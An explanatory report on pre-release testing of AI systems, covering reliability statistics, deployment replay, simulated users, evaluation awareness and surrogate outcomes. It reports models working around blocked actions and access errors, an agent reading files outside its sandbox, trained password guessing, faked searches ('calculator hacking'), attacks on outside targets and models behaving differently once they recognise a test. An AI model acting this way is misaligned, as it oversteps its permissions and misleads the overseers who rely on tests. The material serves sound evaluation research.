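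Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each hour has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 hours. To succeed at 99% of 1,000-hour tasks, an agent could fail only about once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure.

The model also gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds with probability q is

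T(q) = half-life × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The longest task an agent can do with 80% success is about a third of its half-life, and with 99% success it is about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours could therefore reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes.

Ord tested the idea on METR's results from 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. The constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% rate on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of these lengths is 0.25, fairly close to the predicted 0.32. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of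 the time, while a constant hazard predicts about three times. METR had too few tasks to measure performance confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had about 0.37. Because of these results, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a constant hazard was no longer the most likely description.

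The value of k strongly affects an agent's chance of completing a long task. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through the first hour has a 94% chance of completing 1,000 hours if k is 0.6, 37% if k is 1, and 2% if k is 1.2. A test of one-hour tasks could not distinguish between these three agents.

The data also do not show which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. The two curves are nearly the same at middling success rates but diverge at high ones. According to Ord, the Weibull curve predicts a task length for 99% success that is one-twentieth of what METR's curve predicts.

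This kind of data can also show a falling hazard when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Across all tasks, the failure rate is about 25% in the first hour, 17% in the second and 1% in the eleventh, because by then nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves Hamilton and METR fitted can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

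Repeated runs of the same task help separate the explanations, because runs of a hard task tend to fail together. Zhao used the repeated runs in METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any analysis. The hazard appeared to rise for several frontier models, but in the newer of METR's two datasets this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had actually been timed.

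Even this analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain had 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at longer lengths. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

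Arithmetic chains are very different from agent work, and both models are much weaker than current frontier systems. But the result undermines any method that estimates success on long tasks by multiplying success rates from short ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports the same caution. It tested nine models, and their success fell with length on every task that was not trivial for them. The fall was steepest when one early wrong edit spoiled every later step. It advises people who approve agents that a pass at a benchmark's usual length reveals almost nothing about performance twenty steps later.

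### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

The rule of three counts every safe answer equally, even though one question may have no realistic chance of producing a dangerous answer while another would produce one in every thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in a much larger set of queries than it tests.

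The researchers first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers, or sometimes by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. Then they take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and look at how the probability rises towards the highest of them.

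The growth tends to follow a regular pattern. If P is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n, −ln(P) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose P is 1 in a million for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000, so that −ln(P) has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, P should be about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

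To fit the line, Jones and colleagues give each query the score −ln(−ln(P)). For the highest-scoring queries, this score should rise linearly with ln(n). Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods, explains why this pattern is common.

The researchers tested their forecasts on sets of up to 90,000 queries asking for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all settings, including some that started from only 100 queries, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The researchers also usefully forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but those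 answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but without the forecast, a test of 900 queries with no failures would give the evaluator only an upper bound of 1 in 300. The method can require a lot of grading, since sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 answers to grade. Each line is also fitted to only ten points, so a forecast can change a good deal from one sample to the next.

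The forecasts cover more queries of the same kind, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt. The method also does not shorten the time a harm takes to appear. It could help the district estimate how often the tutor will give a dangerous answer among millions of conversations, but not whether pupils will have learned less by June.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

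Tests of self-driving cars face the same limits. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the exact version of the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

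That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were about the same as human drivers', testers would have to observe around 96 deaths to measure it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any would be enough to compare those rates with human ones. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths before cars go on sale.

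Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test implies about the future. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a failure-free test, there is an even chance that the system will run for as long again without failing. After two clean weeks, the district could be 95% confident of only the next 18 hours, and the chance of a full year without a failure would be 4%. Civil aircraft at the time were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. To establish even a 50% chance of a billion clean hours from testing alone, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

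Finding and fixing faults improves a system, but with diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free test period has to start again after each fix.

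Evaluators also draw on knowledge from outside the test. They may know that an earlier version worked well, that the developer's methods have a good record, or that the design limits the damage a failure can do. The formula can include such knowledge, in the simplest case as extra running time without a serious failure. If the tutor's previous version ran for 300 days without a serious failure, and the district treats the new version as equivalent, the new version's chance of a year without one rises from 4% to 46%.

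Almost all of that gain comes from the claim that the two versions are equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A development method's good record also adds less than one might hope. If the method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92%, far short of what an aircraft needs.

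Adding a separate filter to the tutor lets the district test each part against a less demanding failure rate. Suppose the tutor mishandles 1 in 1,000 conversations with pupils at risk, and the filter misses 1 in 100 of the bad answers. If the two fail independently, a bad answer reaches a pupil in 1 in 100,000 of those conversations. The district could support these rates with about 3,000 trials of the tutor and 300 of the filter, all without a failure, instead of 300,000 trials of the whole system. But an ambiguous message that causes the tutor to fail may also cause the filter to fail. If the filter misses half of the tutor's bad answers, the combined rate rises to 1 in 2,000. Experiments with independently written programs have found this kind of overlap, so the filter's 300 trials should use actual bad answers from the tutor.

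Mathematical proof can in principle cover cases that no test reaches, but it applies to a formal description of a system, which may leave out something that matters in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion is to depend less on software. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good its developers believed it to be, so designers had to add separate protection.

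Some engineers objected that design faults do not have meaningful probabilities and that asking for them encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that without numbers nobody can judge which development practices work better. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. By then, cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure.

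### What breaks the calculations

All of these formulas apply to independent trials, and conversations with the same person are rarely independent. Suppose 500 pupils in the district have 20 conversations each, for a total of 10,000. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between them. With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the 10,000 conversations are equivalent to about 950 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 320.

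Running one test question many times has the same weakness. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A new question usually adds more information than another run of an old one.

Test inputs also have to resemble real use. If 1 in 1,000 conversations involves a pupil in distress, a test of 3,000 typical conversations will contain about three. Evaluators can instead write 3,000 conversations with distressed pupils, as OpenAI did on a smaller scale for self-harm. If all of them go well, the failure rate in this group is probably below 1 in 1,000. The group then adds less than one failure per million conversations, if the written conversations resemble the real ones. Deployment simulation, in which developers replay past conversations with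 a new model, can bring tests closer to real use. Evaluation awareness can still distort the results, however realistic the questions are.

Even a representative test goes out of date. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that any software update to a self-driving car, or any change in its surroundings, may invalidate the evidence from miles it has already driven. He adds that the human crash rate varies so much with circumstances that it is hard to choose a fair figure for comparison. An evaluator who adds up conversations from several versions of the tutor assumes that none of the updates made it worse.

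Finally, someone has to notice the failure. If reviewers recognise only a share d of the visible cases, the number of users needed becomes

N ≈ 3 / (p × F(w) × d)

If reviewers miss half the cases, the 28-day test in the earlier example needs about 420,000 users instead of 210,000. Any delay between a harm becoming visible and someone detecting it shortens the useful window further.

A harm that also happens without the AI is harder still to recognise. A dangerous answer in the tutor's records clearly came from the tutor, but a pupil's marks can fall for other reasons. Suppose 1% of pupils would fall behind anyway, and the tutor raises that to 1.1%. The extra harm affects 1 pupil in 1,000. If the district could tell which cases the tutor caused, 3,000 pupils would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Because it can't, it would have to compare pupils who use the tutor with pupils who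 do not. For even an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 163,000 pupils in each group, more than sixteen times the district's total.

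## Making tests before release look further ahead

A developer that cannot lengthen its review window can still learn more about later use by choosing different tests. It can replay real conversations with the new model, simulate users over many sessions, start a test at a point that users would reach only after weeks, or begin testing while the model is still in training. Replaying conversations has the best record so far, because OpenAI has compared forecasts made this way with what happened after release.

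### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method with five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
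4. Write grading instructions for each kind, freeze them, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast for after release.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare.

Without the freeze, a gap between forecast and outcome could come from a change in the graders instead of the model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

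They first checked whether deployment simulation could predict which categories would become more or less common. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing safety test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the categories both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%).

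Part of that gap comes from the extremism category, which accounts for three of the six misses by the difficult prompts. Every model had a 0% failure rate on the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the result is nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A forecast that rates will stay the same as the previous model's is hard to improve on. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation came closer to the actual rates than that forecast did in 11 of 20 categories, and on average it did no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer does not know in advance which rates will change that much, so it cannot pick the better forecast for each category.

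The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any large difference from the real rates pointed to the replay set-up. Most of the biggest errors came from that set-up. The researchers suspect the main reason was that OpenAI used different software for the replay than for the live product, which it has since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

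The method's main success also involves calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated search would have found it before release. But the test was retrospective and covered one fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence that the search would find rarer ones.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts did not all come before the release either. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the replay and registered a second on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. With the original March forecasts, deployment simulation did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13).

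The main cost is building the software. After that, the same conversations can be checked for every category of fault, so staff do not have to write a new test for each one. The computing bill grows with the number of replies and faults, and grading 100,000 replies for 20 faults takes two million judgements. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures still need tests that deliberately provoke them.

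The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. So a school district whose AI tutor uses the API could not assume that the forecasts apply to its pupils.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the replay was right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. This accuracy is good enough for a rough warning about common faults.

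### What a single reply leaves out

A new version of the tutor might give away slightly more of each answer than the old one. Each reply would look helpful and a grader would pass it, but pupils would stop attempting the first step themselves and learn less by June. A replay would miss this because the pupil's earlier messages are reactions to the old tutor, and the test ends before the pupil can react to the new one. Many late harms are changes in the user, which a replay can't show because it holds the user fixed.

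Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But they checked those forecasts against conversations from days 7 to 21 after release. Extra turns might still help forecast effects that take months to appear, even if they make little difference to forecasts of the rate of bad replies in that period.

One result suggests the method may be weaker for this kind of harm. The category "emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. For GPT-5.4 the forecast was 10.6 cases per 100,000 turns, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the observed rate was 32.1. The gap between forecast and observed rate could be due to users having grown closer to the chatbot or to a fault in the replay.

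Rates also changed while a single model was in use, so a forecast that is accurate three weeks after release may be wrong by the sixth month. For the typical category, rates varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time.

### Simulated users over many sessions

To study before release how users might change, developers often have a second language model play a user who reacts to each reply and returns for further sessions.

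A model can become less safe even within one long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a model play a user who kept pressing for harmful help. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, responded safely 85–100% of the time on the first turn. The range fell to 38–61% by turn 11 and to 15–44% by turn 101. The experiment used only two harmful requests, so the exact figures may not carry over to other topics. Still, a test that stopped at ten turns would have missed the later decline.

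Real users rarely push that hard from the start. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses simulated patients who start with everyday stress and gradually move towards points where a chatbot might overstep its role, so that no single message triggers a refusal. OpenAI runs similar tests on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and grades every reply in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three.

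Simulating months is harder. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) followed 20 simulated students for 50 days under chatbots with different instructions. With a chatbot that incited them, the students' average dependence on AI ended at 0.63 and their self-reliance at 0.26. With one that redirected them to real life, the figures were 0.04 and 0.83. But in the second run, each student who consulted the chatbot dropped to zero dependence as a result. Real habits do not disappear like that, so the figures depend heavily on how the simulation works. The simulation could help the school district decide what to measure, but it could not predict how many pupils will become dependent.

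The best evidence on realism comes from shorter tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who did 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once, seldom showed real uncertainty, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

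Cooperative simulated users make the system look better than it is, while adversarial ones can produce failures that ordinary users would seldom meet. Evaluators can check for both problems by comparing the simulated conversations with real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does this by sorting both into clusters of similar behaviour and comparing how common each cluster is.

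There is little real data on use over months to compare tests with. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over several months. This data is valuable, but ten people are far too few to represent a population. The paper also cites a warning from an earlier benchmark that a 20-turn session cannot reach the depth of disclosure found in a longer relationship.

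The computation a conversation requires also grows faster than its length, because a model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. Ten times as many turns can mean up to a hundred times as much text to process, although storing earlier results reduces the repeated computation.

### Long agent tasks in changing surroundings

An agent's later work depends on what it remembers and on files, tools and rules that may have changed since it began. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten. With the higher limit, the rate of unsafe results rose from 62.9% to 80.0% in the category for errors that accumulate over many steps, but stayed at 62.9% in the category for agents that drift from their objective. Longer runs are worth their cost for faults that grow with length, and evaluators can save money by testing for other faults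 in short runs.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests memory by simulating a user's sessions over a week, a month or a quarter. Facts about the user appear, change and go out of date, and the simulator records the correct state of the memory after each session so that graders can check whether the system uses stale information. The number of memory operations, including changes, grows from about 103 in a week to 1,171 in a quarter. *Momento* (2026) adds users who change their preferences and return to unfinished tasks, and counts a task as successful only if the final database, the reply and the sequence of tools are all correct.

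The school district could ask for a similar test of the tutor. The simulated syllabus would change in January, and graders would check in a simulated March whether the tutor still taught the old one. Such a test can show that the tutor handles a known change badly, but it can't cover changes that nobody thought to include.

Agents also need tools, and testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this model the original record of the task, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that had to pick the real run from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without these aids, the judge chose the simulated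 run 11.6% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that replaying past work predicts real behaviour. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding work inside OpenAI with GPT-5.4 itself, they found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 serious flags for behaviour such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards this mainly as evidence about its own internal use. The replay also regenerates only the agent's last turn, though that turn may include many actions.

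Tests before release still don't cover full-length runs well. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 had relatively little coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

### Starting from late states

Evaluators can test how the tutor handles message 201 by loading a saved conversation with the first 200 messages, instead of generating them each time. They can also start a test from a full memory or a half-finished task.

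OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. In one test, each run began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked the agent's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, each run began after the agent had hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

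*PersistBench* (2026) applies the same idea to memory. It gives a model stored facts about a user and checks whether the next reply brings up those facts where they do not belong or uses them to flatter the user. It also places 150 of its questions at the end of short simulated conversations to test whether the results hold in more natural use.

Starting a test late in a conversation takes little computation, because each trial may need only one reply. But as with the written conversations about self-harm, evaluators need to know how often users reach that state. If 2% of the tutor's conversations pass 200 messages and the tutor fails in 5% of those, 1 conversation in 1,000 contains such a failure. Evaluators can get the 2% figure from real logs for an existing product, but not for a new one.

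A saved state usually comes from an older model, and the new one might have steered the conversation elsewhere. This seems to be a limited problem for chat. In the GPT-5.4 study, using conversations with an older model would have caused a 2.5-fold error even with a perfect replay. The problem is probably worse for agents, since each action can change the files that the next one depends on. A reasonable compromise is to run some long tasks in full with the new model, save the states where trouble begins, and start many short tests from those.

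### When the model recognises the test

All these tests lose value if the model recognises them. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured failure rate is half the real one, and if it recognises 99%, the measured rate is one-hundredth of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct this underestimate.

Models are good at telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked which came from tests. It labeled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It raised the subject less often without being asked. In runs designed to detect scheming, it mentioned in its written reasoning that it was in an alignment test 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

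Suspicions of being tested appear more often in newer models' outputs. Apollo Research, which had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, found them in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Given the short testing time and how often these suspicions appeared, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that stated awareness of being tested was significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

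Training may be part of the reason models can tell when they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research recalled that some alignment training in a joint study with OpenAI had at least doubled a model's awareness of tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

Replaying real work reduces models' awareness of being tested but does not eliminate it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Voiced awareness therefore probably doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unvoiced awareness could,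 since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always voice its awareness.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test overstates the danger. However, AISI noted that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of real environments simulated before acting out of bounds.

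Evaluators should therefore report, next to every failure rate, how often the model's output mentioned being tested, and also give the failure rate with those runs excluded. If the two failure rates differ a lot, the test needs more realistic material before anyone relies on it.

### Testing during training

A developer can also start testing before the model is finished. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 throughout post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Relatively early in that stage, staff noticed a fault in some practice tasks that had the model operate a computer. The tasks opened on a login screen but did not supply a password, so training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords or creating new access keys.

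Anthropic then built a test from tasks without this fault and found that the habit had spread to them. Every model it tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of runs. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training, early enough to help future models, but the finished Mythos 5.1 still had the habit.

Repeated tests during training also show whether a trait is changing. GPT-6 Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Because monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, a test of an early snapshot could have made the finished model look easier to monitor than it is. In Mythos 5.1, by contrast, the rate of reasoning about graders stayed fairly constant once Anthropic separated the tasks by type and length.

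More calendar time helps most in detecting late harms. With a usable snapshot three months before release, the tutor's developer could run a 12-week study with volunteers and have results before its release decision. Because the snapshot may differ from the final version, the developer should run the same tests on both and give the study less weight if the results differ greatly. Similar scores would not prove that the slow effects are the same.

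Evaluators who save test transcripts can later search them for newly discovered faults in models that people already use. An outside partner testing Claude Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test without anyone noticing.

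### Dividing a ten-day window

The plan below shows how the tutor's developer could divide ten business days, the length of METR's latest documented windows. It assumes that staff have already sampled past conversations, checked the graders against human judgement and saved a set of late states. The split is a judgement call that gives the most time to the methods with the best evidence that they predict real use.

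| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Start the long agent tasks and simulated-user runs, which continue in the background, and check that the replay matches the live product |
| 2–4 | Replay real conversations, search for new faults, freeze the graders and record the forecasts |
| 5–6 | Test late states, such as long conversations, full memories and recently blocked actions |
| 7 | Read the finished long runs and start short tests from the points where trouble began |
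| 8 | Measure evaluation awareness in each test and recalculate the failure rates without the affected runs |
| 9 | Repeat the relevant tests after any fix |
| 10 | Write down each forecast, the date for checking it, and the harms that no test covered |

The long runs start first because nobody can speed them up later. The plan gives them only one day of staff time because simulated users are the least proven of these methods and a second week of simulated conversations would add little. The plan includes a replay check on day 1 because OpenAI's largest errors came from that source. If a fix on day 9 changes the model substantially, the forecasts from days 2 to 4 no longer apply to the version to be released, and the developer should repeat the replay even if that delays the release.

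An outside evaluator without access to private conversations could spend one replay day on public conversations and the other two on late states. For a coding agent, it would be better to spend two of the replay days on full-length tasks, rerunning old tests after every change, because most of the known damage builds up over successive changes.

However the ten days are divided, testing will end before the June exam, so evidence linking the tutor's answers to what pupils know by then has to come from elsewhere.

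## Predicting long-run effects from early signals

A surrogate outcome is an early measure used in place of a later one, as weekly quiz marks might be used in place of a June exam. Researchers in medicine and economics have long used surrogates to avoid waiting years for a result. When the product changes, the surrogate has to show how that change will affect the later outcome. Some measures that predict the outcome well fail badly at this.

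### Heart drugs that improved the early measure

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths too. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST, 1991) tested this. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the researchers first tried the drugs on each patient to find those whose irregular beats fell by 80–90%. They then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo.

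After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. The researchers stopped using both drugs. They also cut short a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, partly because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later report on both trials.

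Milder problems such as fainting and non-fatal heart failure were equally common in the drug and placebo groups, so counting them would not have given a warning.

If the extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have affected survival. Deaths rose, so the drugs must also have done harm in some other way, which the researchers could not identify.

### Prentice's condition

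In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the later outcome and X what was known about the person beforehand, then

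P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

The surrogate must also help to predict Y, or it would be useless.

Suppose two pupils started the year alike and now have the same quiz marks, but one has used a new version of the tutor and the other the old one. If the condition holds, they have the same chance of passing the exam. The condition fails if the new version affects exam results in a way that quiz marks do not reflect, for example by making pupils give up sooner on hard problems.

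A hidden trait can break the condition too, even if the tutor affects the exam only through what the quiz measures. Conscientious pupils may do well on both for reasons unrelated to the tutor, and past records would then exaggerate how much improving a pupil's quiz mark would improve their exam mark. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden traits can even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of users who stay.

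*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking them requires the later outcome for people who received the treatment, and by then nobody needs the surrogate to judge that treatment. A successful check can still support using the same surrogate for the next similar treatment.

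### Combining several early measures

One early measure seldom captures every way in which a product affects people. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several measures in three steps:

1. In past data, estimate how the early measures together predict the later outcome. The prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
2. In the new experiment, calculate the index for each participant from their early measures.
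3. Subtract the average index of the control group from that of the treated group. The difference is the predicted long-run effect.

In the simplest case, each measure has a weight estimated from past data, and the predicted effect is the weighted sum of the changes in those measures.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients, with nine years of records. In Riverside, where the experiment included 5,445 people, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers built an index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites. Using only the first 18 months of data from Riverside, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect in those 18 months would last gave 11.7 points, an overestimate because the early gains faded.

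The index did much worse with less data, predicting only 1.1 points after three months. Part of its later success was guaranteed because the nine-year average includes the first 18 months.

The accuracy of the 18-month prediction depends heavily on Prentice's condition. Without that assumption, the same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues could check the condition because they had the full nine years of data, and they found almost no remaining link between the programme and employment after accounting for 18 months of surrogates. A company with only early data cannot run this check.

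*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, this one in business. After the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company already did.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI products

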